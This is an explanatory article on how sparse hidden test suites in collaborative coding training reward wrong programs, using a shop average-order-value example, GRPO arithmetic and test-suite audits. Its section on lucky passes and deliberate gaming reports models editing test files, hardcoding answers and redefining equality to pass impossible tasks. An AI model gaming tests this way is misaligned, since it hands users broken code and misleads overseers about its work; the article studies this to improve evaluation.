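# Sparse hidden test suites that reward incorrect code in collaborative coding training

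## How a coding assistant is trained on conversations and hidden tests

A coding assistant is a language model that writes programs from requests in ordinary language. Developers first train the model to predict text, and many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the scoring procedure is usually a set of tests, which run the program on some inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Tests run quickly and take little compute, but they check only the inputs that someone thought to include.

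People rarely say everything they want in a first message, so some developers train assistants on conversations where the assistant can ask questions before writing code. A second language model usually plays the user, because training with real people would be slow and expensive. Hidden tests still determine the reward. If the tests don't check something the user wanted, a program that gets it wrong earns the same reward as one that gets it right.

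### One training episode

Each training task comes with a *reference solution*, a program that the designers treat as correct. Running it on the test inputs produces the expected outputs, and the *simulated user* (the language model that plays the human) reads it to answer questions. The assistant sees neither the reference solution nor the *hidden tests*, the inputs and expected outputs used to grade its final code.

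Suppose the manager of an online shop wants a function for average order value. The opening request gives the function's name and explains that each order is a record with a `total` and a `status`. The manager wants refunded orders left out, but the request does not mention this. It is a *hidden requirement*: something the program must do that the opening request omits and that the assistant can learn by asking. The reference solution contains it:

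```python
def average_order_value(orders):
    kept = [o for o in orders if o["status"] != "refunded"]
    if not kept:
        return 0
    return sum(o["total"] for o in kept) / len(kept)
```

An assistant that guesses may follow the opposite convention, which is widely used, and get this manager's function wrong. The e-commerce company Shopify, for example, computes average order value without adjusting for later returns.

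In a good conversation, the assistant asks whether refunded orders count. The simulated user finds the filter in the reference solution and answers that they don't. The assistant may also ask what an empty list should return before it submits its program, which ends the conversation. Ten hidden tests then run, and the reward is 1 if all ten pass and 0 otherwise. This is a *terminal reward*, a single score given at the end and credited to every turn. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark for such training that has this form, including the ten tests.

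Now look at what the ten tests contain. One has an empty list, another a single order, others have long lists or very large totals. In all of them every order has the status "paid". An assistant that never asked about refunds might submit this:

```python
def average_order_value(orders):
    if not orders:
        return 0
    return sum(o["total"] for o in orders) / len(orders)
```

The code passes all ten tests. But for paid orders of 20 and 40 and a refunded order of 90, it returns 50 instead of the 30 the manager wanted.

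This program is a *false positive*, incorrect code that passes every test and is rewarded. A *false negative* is correct code that fails a test and isn't rewarded. False negatives occur when tests require something nobody asked for. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found nine programming problems out of 154 whose tests rejected answers that the problem statement arguably allowed. For one of them, the expected output was chosen arbitrarily from several valid ones, so a correct program could match it only by luck.

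### Running a line is not checking it

Software engineers often judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the program that runs during the tests. The ten tests have full coverage because they run every line of the reference solution, including the refund filter, but they would all still pass if someone deleted the filter.

A *mutant* is a copy of a correct program with one small planted bug, such as the missing filter. Mutants give a more direct measure of a suite than coverage does, because they show whether any test fails when the code is wrong.

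Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage because it requires the status check to come out both ways. Measuring it would expose the gap in the ten tests, but completing it would not necessarily close the gap. For example, an eleventh test with paid orders of 20 and 40 and a refunded order of 30 would complete branch coverage. The wrong program would compute 90 / 3 = 30 and the right one 60 / 2 = 30, so the wrong program would still pass as a false positive.

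Gaps of this sort are common in ordinary software. In *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026), Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain took eleven open-source Java projects and forced each branch that the tests had exercised to go the other way. For 18% of the branch outcomes that the tests covered, no test failed. In one of their small examples, a method decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Adding a test with two intervals far apart covers no new branch, but it catches two planted faults that the original test missed. The 18% somewhat overstates the number of real gaps, because about a third of the changes in a sample of 22 undetected ones didn't affect the program's results. Half of the sample needed a new input rather than a stricter check on an old one, as does the refund example. An older measure also found unchecked code. David Schuler and Andreas Zeller traced which statements influence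 a value that some test examines, and according to *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022), an average of 24% of the statements that ran influenced no such value.

Training depends on a narrower measure than any of these figures, *requirement coverage*, written c, which is the probability that at least one hidden test fails code that violates a given requirement. With the original ten tests, c is 0 for the refund requirement and may be close to 1 for the rule about empty lists, so a single number for the whole suite would hide the difference. c is a probability because a program can violate the same requirement in different ways, and the tests may catch only some of them. For example, the eleventh test passes a program that ignores refunds, but it fails one that drops refunded totals from the sum and still divides by the total number of orders, since that gives 60 /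 3 = 20. If assistants made these two mistakes equally often and no others, c for the refund requirement would be 0.5 with the eleventh test included.

If each of ten tests independently had a 5% chance of exposing the refund error, the chance that at least one would expose it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tests that come from one author or one model probably share omissions, which would make the figure lower.

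A *sparse test suite* leaves many required behaviours unchecked. In papers on reinforcement learning, "sparse" instead describes a reward that arrives rarely. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls rewards in multi-turn tasks "sparse and delayed" because they arrive only when the task is over. The two problems are separate, since a thorough suite that runs once, at the end of the conversation, gives a reward that is sparse in time but still catches the refund error. Scoring every turn would remove the delay, but the suite would still lack the refund test.

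### From reward to update

The training algorithm has to turn that 1 or 0 into a change in the model's weights. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and scores each attempt against the rest of its group. For an attempt with reward r, the *group-normalised advantage* is

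A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive A makes every token (word or word fragment) of the attempt more probable in future, a negative A makes it less probable, and the size of A sets the strength of the push. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model.

In collaborative training, each attempt is a whole conversation. *MIMESIS* (2026), a method for building simulated users, samples groups of complete conversations between the assistant and a user model whose weights stay fixed, then trains the assistant only on the words it wrote itself. In the simplest version, every assistant turn gets the same advantage, so the questions the assistant asked become more or less likely depending on how the final program scores.

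This table uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic for eight conversations about the shop's function. The last two columns show what one good refund test would change.

| Conversations | What happened | Reward, ten tests | A | Reward with a refund test | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Asked about refunds, correct code | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 | Never asked, code counts refunds | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |
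| 2 | Code crashes on an empty list | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −0.77 |

With the original tests, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the update reinforces the three wrong programs exactly as much as the three right ones. For 0/1 rewards, a passing program's advantage depends only on the share of the group that passes, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) makes explicit, and false positives count towards that share. Adding one test makes the wrong programs' advantage negative and more than doubles the right programs' advantage.

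If all eight conversations pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to learning from outcomes, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). A rollout is one sampled attempt. On ColBench, with five conversations per group, Kong and colleagues found that 31% to 35% of groups had identical outcomes early in training. In most of these groups, every conversation probably failed, since the untrained models solved only about 15% of the tasks. The count therefore shows how often the outcome reward gave no learning signal, but it is little evidence about false positives.

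Preference training uses pairs of conversations about the same task. The one with the higher reward is "chosen" and the other is "rejected". The multi-turn form of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that Zhou and colleagues tested raises the probability of the assistant's words in the chosen conversation relative to those in the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Sparse tests spoil the pairs in two ways. If one conversation produces a program that wrongly counts refunds and the other produces a program that crashes, the refund-counting conversation is chosen. If the other conversation is one where the assistant asked about refunds and got the function right, both score 1 and can't form a pair. The one comparison that could teach the model to ask about refunds therefore never enters the training data.

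### Lucky passes and deliberate gaming

The assistant does not have to cheat for this to happen. The program that counts refunds is an honest attempt at the request. Nothing in the conversation reveals that a refund test is missing, and the assistant would have written the same code had the test been there. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls such cases natural false positives and contrasts them with engineered exploits, such as code that rewrites its own evaluator or hardcodes the answers to known tests. Because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time, natural false positives are a *systematic error*, a grading mistake that recurs for the same kind of output. They do not average out over many attempts, as random grading mistakes tend to, so a model can learn to trigger them.

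A model normally needs to see the tests to game them deliberately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, so a model could pass only by violating the task. When it could read and edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 "passed" 76% of one set of impossible software-repair tasks. Models edited the test files, wrote special cases for particular inputs, or redefined equality so that every comparison was true. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero. On a set of short programming problems, stricter instructions alone cut GPT-5's pass rate from 92% to 1%.

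Neither remedy helps with the shop's function, because its tests are already hidden and an instruction to respect the specification can't help the assistant meet a requirement it hasn't been told about. The near-zero figure also depends on how Zhong and colleagues built their tasks. Their hidden tests contradict the specification, so code is almost impossible to get past them by accident. Code that handles refunds incorrectly can very easily pass the shop's hidden tests, because none of them check refunds.

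Gabor and colleagues put "heuristic solutions" in a separate category. These are programs with some real structure that take a shortcut on part of the problem, for instance by solving small inputs properly and returning 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. They count these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, their term for plain cheating. In three cases, a shortcut by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the test cases were badly distributed. They also found sincere attempts that passed every visible test but failed a single held-out one. Some of these had missed an edge case and would have been counted as correct without that test.

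## Audits: how much accepted code is wrong

To audit a test suite, researchers take programs it accepted and run them against a stricter suite. Any program that fails was a false positive. In the best-known audit, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examined HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks that was then a standard measure of progress in code generation. Each task gives a model a function's name and a short description, and a few tests check the function it writes. HumanEval had 9.6 tests per task on average, close to the ten in the shop example, and half the tasks had seven or fewer. MBPP, another common benchmark, had three per task.

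### How EvalPlus adds tests

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool that first gives ChatGPT a task's reference solution and a few existing inputs. ChatGPT then writes about 30 new inputs meant to reach difficult cases. It can follow conditions that a random generator would usually break, such as requiring the input to be a palindrome, but it is too slow and expensive to write thousands of inputs.

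A simple program therefore generates the remaining inputs. It picks an input at random and makes a small change suited to its type, such as adding 1 to a whole number or subtracting 1, removing or repeating an item in a list, or deleting part of a string. Liu and colleagues call this type-aware mutation. Unlike mutation testing, which alters programs, it alters their inputs. Each new input joins the pool and can be changed again, and an hour of this produces up to about 1,000 inputs per task. EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's program on all of them and counts any difference in output as a failure.

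Random changes also produce inputs the function was never meant to handle, such as a negative length. A correct program may do anything with those, so testing on them would create false negatives. For 83 of the 164 tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote *contracts*, conditions such as `n > 0` that an input must satisfy, and EvalPlus discards inputs that break them. HumanEval+, the resulting benchmark, averages 764.1 tests per task.

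One program that the larger suite exposed was ChatGPT's attempt to return the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. It had this form:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
    common_elements.sort()
    return list(set(common_elements))
```

The program sorts the shared elements, but its last line converts the sorted list to a set and back. Python sets don't preserve order, so the sorting can be lost. HumanEval's tests missed this because the right answers included lists like `[2, 3]` and `[2, 3, 4]`. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots and puts each whole number from 0 to 7 in the slot with the same number, so these lists come out in ascending order by luck. The number 8 wraps around to slot 0, so when HumanEval+ passes in `[6, 8, 1]` twice, the program returns `[8, 1, 6]` instead of `[1, 6, 8]`.

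The description explicitly asked for sorted output. The original tests ran every line of the program and compared its whole output with the right answer, but none of their inputs made the wrong program behave differently from a correct one.

### From a lower score to a share of accepted code

GPT-4, given one program per task, solved 88.4% of the tasks under the original tests and 76.2% under HumanEval+. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. These scores are from 2023, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

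GPT-4's fall of 12.2 percentage points is a share of all tasks, including those it failed under both suites. In training, only accepted programs earn the reward, so the more useful figure is the share of accepted programs that were wrong:

(88.4 − 76.2) / 88.4 = 13.8%

That is 20 of 145 programs. The two figures differ widely for a weak model such as CodeGen 2B, a small model from 2022, which lost only 3.7 points even though 15% of its accepted programs were wrong.

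The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Liu and colleagues published.

| Model | Passed HumanEval | Also passed HumanEval+ | Share of accepted programs that were wrong | Share of wrong programs that HumanEval accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 14% | 51% (20 of 39) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 13% | 27% (16 of 60) |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 117 | 110 | 6% | 13% (7 of 54) |
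| StarCoder 15B | 56 | 48 | 14% | 7% (8 of 116) |
| CodeGen 2B | 40 | 34 | 15% | 5% (6 of 130) |

The last column is closest to requirement coverage, since it measures the share of wrong programs that got through. HumanEval's tests caught 95% of CodeGen's wrong programs but only about half of GPT-4's. Weak models probably write a lot of code that fails on almost any input, while the errors that remain in a strong model's code show up only in unusual cases. If so, an unchanged test suite that looks adequate at the start of training becomes less adequate as the model improves.

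False positives also depend on which mistakes a model tends to make. ChatGPT passed slightly more tasks than Phind-CodeLlama under HumanEval's original tests but had more than twice as many false positives, so it ranked lower on HumanEval+.

### The gap for newer models

On HumanEval itself, the gap between the original tests and the stricter HumanEval+ tests has nearly closed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passes 95.24% of HumanEval+, so at most 4.8% of its programs that pass the original tests could fail the stricter ones. The tasks have been public since 2021, though, so the model may have learned some of the answers in training.

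The gap is much larger when the request leaves a requirement out. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes, a set of 186 requests for features in real Python projects. Human programmers had introduced a security hole when they built each feature, and the requests don't mention these holes. The model's code passed the functional tests on 84.4% of the tasks, but it passed both the functional and security tests on only 21.5%. So about 75% of the code that passed the functional tests failed the security tests. The true share of insecure code is probably a little lower, because human-written security tests also reject some secure code.

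This is much closer to the shop's missing refund test than HumanEval is, because neither the request nor the functional tests mention the requirement. An important difference is that even a good programmer has to ask how a particular manager treats refunds, but already knows that strangers shouldn't be able to read a database. An assistant can therefore learn to write secure code without learning to ask about missing requirements.

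### Which of the extra tests mattered

Running 764 tests per task is slow, so Liu and colleagues looked for a small subset that would be nearly as effective. They kept HumanEval's own tests and tried three goals for the subset: running every branch of the reference solution that the full suite runs, catching every mutant the full suite catches, and rejecting every wrong program by other models that the full suite rejects. For each goal, a greedy algorithm repeatedly added the test that covered the most remaining branches, mutants or programs. When they evaluated a model, they left its own programs out of the selection so that the tests could not be tailored to it.

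| Goal of the selection | Tests per task | GPT-4's 20 false positives: how many it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Mutants | 11.4 | 9 |
| Other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 16 |
| All three goals | 16.1 | 17 |
| No selection (HumanEval+) | 764.1 | 20 |

Adding about six or seven well-chosen tests to the original ones caught 85% of the wrong programs that adding 750 caught. Tests chosen for branch coverage caught few of them, as the shop example would suggest. Tests chosen to catch mutants did better but still missed more than half, so GPT-4's actual mistakes were evidently often unlike a planted bug such as `<` in place of `<=`. Tests chosen to catch other models' wrong programs did best, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

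This suggests that designers of collaborative training could choose tests with little effort by collecting the programs that assistants write when they don't ask anything, then adding tests until the wrong programs fail. But someone has to know which programs are wrong, and Liu and colleagues knew only because they already had the 764 tests. This method also can't select a test that isn't in the pool of candidates. If every generated order has the status "paid", the pool won't contain a test for refunds.

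### Faulty references and vague descriptions

A comparison with a reference solution is only as good as the reference. Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 of HumanEval's solutions and found 18 of the originals defective. Five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, ten had wrong logic, and three were too slow. One of those with wrong logic checks whether a date is valid. For the months with 30 days, it rejects a date when this condition is true:

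```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition holds for any day above 30, whatever the month. The function therefore rejects 31 December. None of HumanEval's tests exposed the error.

More tests make this problem worse. A test for 31 December whose expected output came from this solution would fail correct code and pass code with the same bug. In collaborative training, the simulated user would read the faulty solution too. If the assistant asked whether 31 December counts as a valid date, a user model that followed the code would say no. Any real person would say yes, but the wrong answer would match the tests, and an audit based on the same reference would not detect the error.

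Liu and colleagues also note that many task descriptions don't say which inputs are allowed or what the function should do in exceptional cases, so capable models can reasonably interpret them in ways that conflict with the tests. Contracts exclude inputs outside the intended range, but they don't specify the correct output when the description is ambiguous about an allowed input. Some of GPT-4's 20 "wrong" programs may be reasonable interpretations of an incomplete description. Liu and colleagues don't estimate how many, so 14% is better read as the share of accepted programs that differ from the reference than as the share with bugs.

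Testing a model on an unstated requirement is unfair if the model can't ask for clarification. HumanEval doesn't allow questions, so such a test partly measures luck. In collaborative training, the model can ask about the requirement, and the test makes asking worthwhile.

### Tests that language models write

Large training sets have too many tasks for people to write all the tests by hand, so developers increasingly have language models write them. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had several open models write test suites for short programming tasks in a single attempt, without step-by-step reasoning. The main error was rejecting correct code rather than accepting incorrect code. The suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, because the models often got the expected outputs wrong and so added requirements that weren't in the task.

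One remedy is to discard any suite that rejects a program known to be correct. This cut wrongful rejections to 5% or less in most cases, but left only 5% to 39% of the suites. It also favours suites that check nothing, since those never reject a correct program. For the weakest model, they made up 43% of the remaining suites. Chen and colleagues did better by keeping the inputs and replacing each wrong expected output with the reference solution's output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, and they caught at least 94% of wrong programs.

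Training set-ups that compute expected outputs from a reference solution, as in the shop example, avoid most of this problem, but they still depend on the choice of inputs. The 94% figure is encouraging about that choice, but it comes from short functions whose descriptions the test writer could read in full.

Results are worse for larger software. For *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects, each with the test that the project's developers had written for it. A requirement describes a starting situation, an action and an expected outcome. Coding agents (models that can read files and run commands) had to write a test from the requirement without seeing the code that fulfils it. Qi and colleagues then ran each test on the real code and, if it passed,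 on mutants of that code. They evaluated eight combinations of agent, model and reasoning setting on 2,051 of the requirements.

OpenAI's Codex CLI with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed most often, writing a test that ran and passed for 82.8% of the requirements. Only 33.8% of the requirements got a test that also caught every planted bug the developers' test caught. This standard is strict, since the developers' tests caught 121 bugs each on average. The agent's passing tests caught 91% of those, and if catching 95% is enough, the success rate rises to 53.9%. But the 91% makes the agent's tests look better than they are, because only 34 of the 121 bugs needed the developers' checks on the outcome to be caught. The rest broke the program so badly that the developers' tests failed even without those checks.

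Of the inadequate tests, 78% passed even though they ran code containing at least one planted bug that the developers' test caught. In a sample, Qi and colleagues traced at least 90% of the inadequate tests to something the requirement left unstated, either how to set up the situation or what exactly to check. In one project, 25 requirements named only a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. Only 9 of the agents' 320 passing tests for these requirements were fully adequate. On 17 such requirements, stating the missing expectation raised one agent's count of fully adequate tests from 2 to 14.

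The test writer can lack the same information as the assistant. If a model writes the hidden tests from the shop manager's opening request, it has no more reason than the assistant to cover refunds. It needs to be given the hidden requirements, either written out or in the reference solution.

Seeing a program's requirements may not be enough to write tests that cover them. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications, with a median length of about 5,600 words, for 165 command-line programs and asked for complete test suites. The programs had an average of 74 mutants each, and every mutant violated a single requirement, so the share of mutants a suite catches is close to its average requirement coverage. A perfect score was possible, since the programs' reference suites caught every mutant.

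Claude Opus 5 caught the most, at 55.5%, although 96.1% of its tests were valid, meaning that the correct program passed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%, and the other four models caught less than 40%. Pooling the suites of three models raised the total to only 59%. When the same agents wrote the programs themselves, the two best passed over 90% of the reference tests, so they understood the specifications well. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests didn't help either (38.1% against 37.7%), since the program gives the right output for any input but doesn't suggest which inputs to try.

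The errors are mundane. One specification requires a search command to accept several file paths, but a mutant ignores all but the first. Opus tested the command with two files and caught the error, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed the error. Another program should generate a completion script for a particular command shell, but a mutant generates one for a different shell. Opus checked only that the script was long and mentioned the right commands, so the mutant passed.

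The 55.5% probably understates how often such suites would catch a typical mistake, because Egashira and colleagues designed the mutants to be hard to notice. For 73% of the mutants, exactly one reference test fails. But the specifications in the study are far more complete than most. On 30 programs with extensive documentation by their developers, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the detailed specification and 4.0% when it worked from that documentation.

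Models do better at writing tests for single functions with a fixed list of faults. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), which used functions for engineering simulations, 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's tests accepted the correct function and rejected every faulty version. The figure was 64.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 74.3% for the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, even though Opus was much better at writing the functions (78.8% against 54.1%). Developers can't assume that the model that writes the best code will also write the best tests.

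### Comparison with human-written tests

Those studies measure model-written tests against a demanding standard. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored*, found that people may not write better tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written a software tool and its 1,423 tests over several weeks, mostly deciding for itself when to add a test. Leith compared a sample of these with tests from Django and Pandas, two large Python projects with mostly human-written tests.

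Leith undid the code change that came with each test and checked whether the test then failed. It did for 96.6% of Claude's tests, 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of Pandas's. When small bugs were planted in the lines the change had touched, Claude's tests caught 53%, Django's 48% and Pandas's 45%. With bugs anywhere in the code that a test runs, the figures were 46%, 50% and 46%. A review of each test's design found critical flaws in 2.0% of Claude's tests, 1.5% of Django's and 0.3% of Pandas's, only twelve tests in all. In another project, 10.3% of the tests by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier had critical flaws, against 3.7% of those by later versions.

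These results are compatible with TestSuiteBench. Human and model-written tests can be equally good and still miss many bugs. In Leith's data, a single test of either kind catches only about half of the bugs planted in the code it covers. The tasks also differ, because in Leith's study Claude was testing code that it was writing at the time. Leith's methods measure whether a test detects a change to that code. If Claude had misunderstood what the tool's user wanted, both the code and the tests would reflect the misunderstanding, and the tests would still count as good in the bug-planting comparisons. The study covers only one language and one family of models.

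Wang and colleagues compared human-written and model-written tests on the same programs. They took 347 tasks that were based on real security fixes and had security tests written by the projects' maintainers, then used AuraForge to write a second set. In AuraForge, one agent studies the public record of the vulnerability, without seeing the code, and lists the ways to exploit it. Another agent then writes tests that carry out each attack and check that it has no effect. AuraForge keeps a suite only if at least one test fails on the old, vulnerable code and passes on the repaired code.

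Both sets of tests then graded 2,450 solutions by coding agents, all of which had passed the functional tests. Of these, 635 were secure and 1,815 were vulnerable.

| | Maintainers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Secure solutions rejected (of 635) | 106 (16.7%) | 18 (2.8%) |
| Vulnerable solutions accepted (of 1,815) | 30 (1.7%) | 25 (1.4%) |
| Vulnerable share of all accepted solutions | 5.4% | 3.9% |

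Wang and colleagues call the rejected secure solutions "false positives" because a failed security test signals a vulnerability, but when the tests are used as a reward, these are false negatives. Most of the 106 secure solutions that the maintainers' tests rejected failed because the tests checked for a detail of the original fix. For example, the machine-learning library Keras once ran hidden code when it loaded a malicious model file. The maintainers' test required an error message containing the words "arbitrary code execution", so it rejected a solution that refused to load the file but worded its error message differently.

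The vulnerable solutions that passed the tests are false positives in the usual sense. Of the 30 that the maintainers' tests accepted, 23 had fixed the vulnerability only for the one input or route that the test covered. AuraForge's tests more often failed to detect the attack at all. One test replaced the program's web client with a stand-in that never followed redirects, although the vulnerability lay in following them.

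Adding either set of security tests to the functional tests cut the share of accepted solutions that were vulnerable from 74% to about 5%. The 5% may be too low, because Wang and colleagues investigated only the solutions on which the two sets disagreed, so they didn't count vulnerabilities that both sets missed. Still, no plausible correction would bring it near 74%. The improvement came from writing a test for the particular requirement and using a known wrong program to confirm that the test could fail. For the shop's function, that would mean writing a refund test and checking that it rejects the version without the filter.

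### From error rates to training

The same error rate can affect training differently depending on how the errors are distributed. If one accepted program in seven is wrong, roughly GPT-4's rate on HumanEval, the errors could be scattered, with a different mistake in each wrong program, so that no particular mistake is rewarded often. They could also be systematic, concentrated in one task out of seven, so that the same mistake receives full reward each time it appears. Even then, the mistake might not affect training unless some other attempts at the task fail, because GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt passes.

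The audits also examine programs from models with fixed weights, whereas training changes the model and the mistakes that the tests have to catch. In none of the audits could the model ask a user questions before writing its code. The audits can show that a program that ignores an unstated requirement often passes, but not how much reward an assistant loses by never asking about that requirement.

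## What an untested requirement does to the reward for asking

Simple algebra shows how much reward an assistant loses by not asking. The result is derived from made-up numbers rather than from an experiment, and no published experiment appears to vary test coverage in collaborative training and count the assistant's questions.

### Asking against guessing

Take one hidden requirement, such as leaving out refunded orders. The assistant either asks about it or guesses, and a program that passes every test earns 1. The comparison needs five quantities:

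- s is the chance that the rest of the program passes its tests.
- a is the chance that the program meets the requirement if the assistant asks. It is below 1 because the simulated user may answer badly or the assistant may misapply the answer.
- g is the chance that the program meets the requirement if the assistant guesses.
- c is the requirement coverage.
- k is whatever a question costs in reward, for instance through a penalty on long conversations.

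A program that violates the requirement still gets past the tests with probability 1 − c. After a question, then, the chance of not failing on this requirement is a + (1 − a)(1 − c), which simplifies to 1 − c(1 − a). For a guess, g takes the place of a. The expected rewards are

reward for asking = s·[1 − c(1 − a)] − k

reward for guessing = s·[1 − c(1 − g)]

and the difference between them is

s·c·(a − g) − k

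The true gain from asking, counted in correct programs, is s·(a − g), provided the tests grade the rest of the program correctly. The reward includes only a share c of that gain but subtracts all of k.

Suppose s = 0.6, a = 0.95 and g = 0.4. Asking then raises the share of correct programs from 0.24 to 0.57, a true gain of 0.33. The table shows the assistant's reward at different levels of coverage.

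| c | Asking, before cost | Guessing | Rewarded gain | Gain after a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.570 | 0.240 | 0.330 | +0.280 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.420 | 0.165 | +0.115 |
| 0.2 | 0.594 | 0.528 | 0.066 | +0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.597 | 0.564 | 0.033 | −0.017 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | −0.050 |

With k = 0.05, asking lowers the net reward when c falls below 0.05 / 0.33, or about 0.15. Even at c = 0.2, where asking still raises the net reward, the guessing assistant earns only 11% less than the asking one before the penalty for asking is subtracted, although 55% of its accepted programs violate the requirement, compared with 4% for the asking one. Lower coverage also raises both assistants' rewards, so a developer who watches only the average reward would think training was going better with the weaker tests.

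### How coverage depends on the tests

If a violation changes the output on a share p of inputs, and each of n tests draws its input independently, then

c = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a violation shows on 5% of inputs, ten tests give a c of about 0.40, as before, and 100 tests miss it about 0.6% of the time. Four tests are enough to lift c above the break-even point of 0.15. If the violation shows on 1% of inputs, ten tests give a c of just under 0.10, and asking doesn't raise the expected reward until there are 17 tests.

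Real tests from the same source share omissions, so they are not independent. Suppose half of all test generators expose the refund error in one test out of ten, and the other half never produce a refunded order. The average rate is still 5%, but 100 tests from a randomly chosen generator catch the error about 50% of the time, compared with 99.4% if the tests were independent. More tests from the same generator add almost nothing.

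*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) approximates this effect by replacing n with a smaller effective number of tests, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the average correlation between tests in whether they catch an error. With ρ = 0.1, 100 tests count as about nine independent ones, and no number of tests counts as more than ten. For the 5% violation, c could then never exceed about 40%. The formula is rough, because correlation alone only slows the rise of c. A firm ceiling exists only if some suites never contain the kind of input that exposes the violation.

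Ma and colleagues collected programming-contest problems and wrong programs that people had submitted for them. Suites of 100 random inputs caught 82.85% of the wrong programs, and the detection rate had almost stopped rising by that point. The suites caught every known wrong program for only 21.89% of the problems. A method that chose inputs based on people's correct and incorrect submissions caught 93.81% with half as many tests.

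If c were 0.83, asking would still be well worthwhile. But the contestants had the full problem statement, so none of their mistakes came from a withheld requirement, and a test writer working from that statement knew what to check. Suites that a model wrote directly, including the expected outputs, mostly caught less than 60%. Ma and colleagues found that models' own programs passed such tests easily. The test writer and the programmer tend to overlook the same cases.

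Code coverage and the share of mutants caught are easier to measure than c, but how well they estimate it may depend on whether the tests were written from correct code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, checked these measures on over 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote tests from the correct code, some of the measures helped to show which model's tests would find real bugs. When the models started from code that already contained the bug, coverage became unreliable, and mutation scores don't apply because they require tests that the starting code passes. A test writer working from a reference solution that lacks a requirement would be in the second situation.

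### What the assistant learns across tasks

The assistant can't see which requirements the tests check, so training reinforces whatever earns more reward on average across tasks that look alike. Suppose the tests catch a missing refund filter 80% of the time in half of the tasks and never in the rest. Average coverage is 0.4, so asking earns 0.132 − 0.05 = 0.082 more than guessing. When gaps are scattered like this, the assistant learns more slowly, but it still learns to ask about refunds in every task, including those where no test checks the answer.

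Gaps that follow a pattern do more damage. If suites nearly always include an empty list (c = 0.9) but rarely check output order (c = 0.05), asking what an empty list should return earns a net 0.247, while asking about the order loses 0.034. The assistant can tell the two questions apart, so it can learn to ask the first and guess the answer to the second. Speed may be another requirement that suites regularly leave untested, since slow code passes when every test input is small.

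Patterns like this are likely when one model writes all the tests. For ColBench, Zhou and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to write the functions, descriptions and tests for 10,000 training tasks, and kept a task only if its function passed its tests. This filter doesn't remove tests that check very little, so any requirement the model tends to leave out of its tests would go unchecked across much of the training set.

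### When every program passes

The comparison so far has used average rewards, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can greatly magnify the effect of a tiny reduction in reward.

Suppose eight conversations about the shop's function all end in programs that pass. Four assistants asked a question and received a reward of 0.95, and four guessed and received 1.0. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.025. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of −1 for asking and +1 for guessing. Reducing the penalty for asking from 0.05 to 0.001 would give exactly the same advantages. Since the penalty is the only source of difference between the rewards, the training signal discourages asking. For groups of two, *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by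 the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

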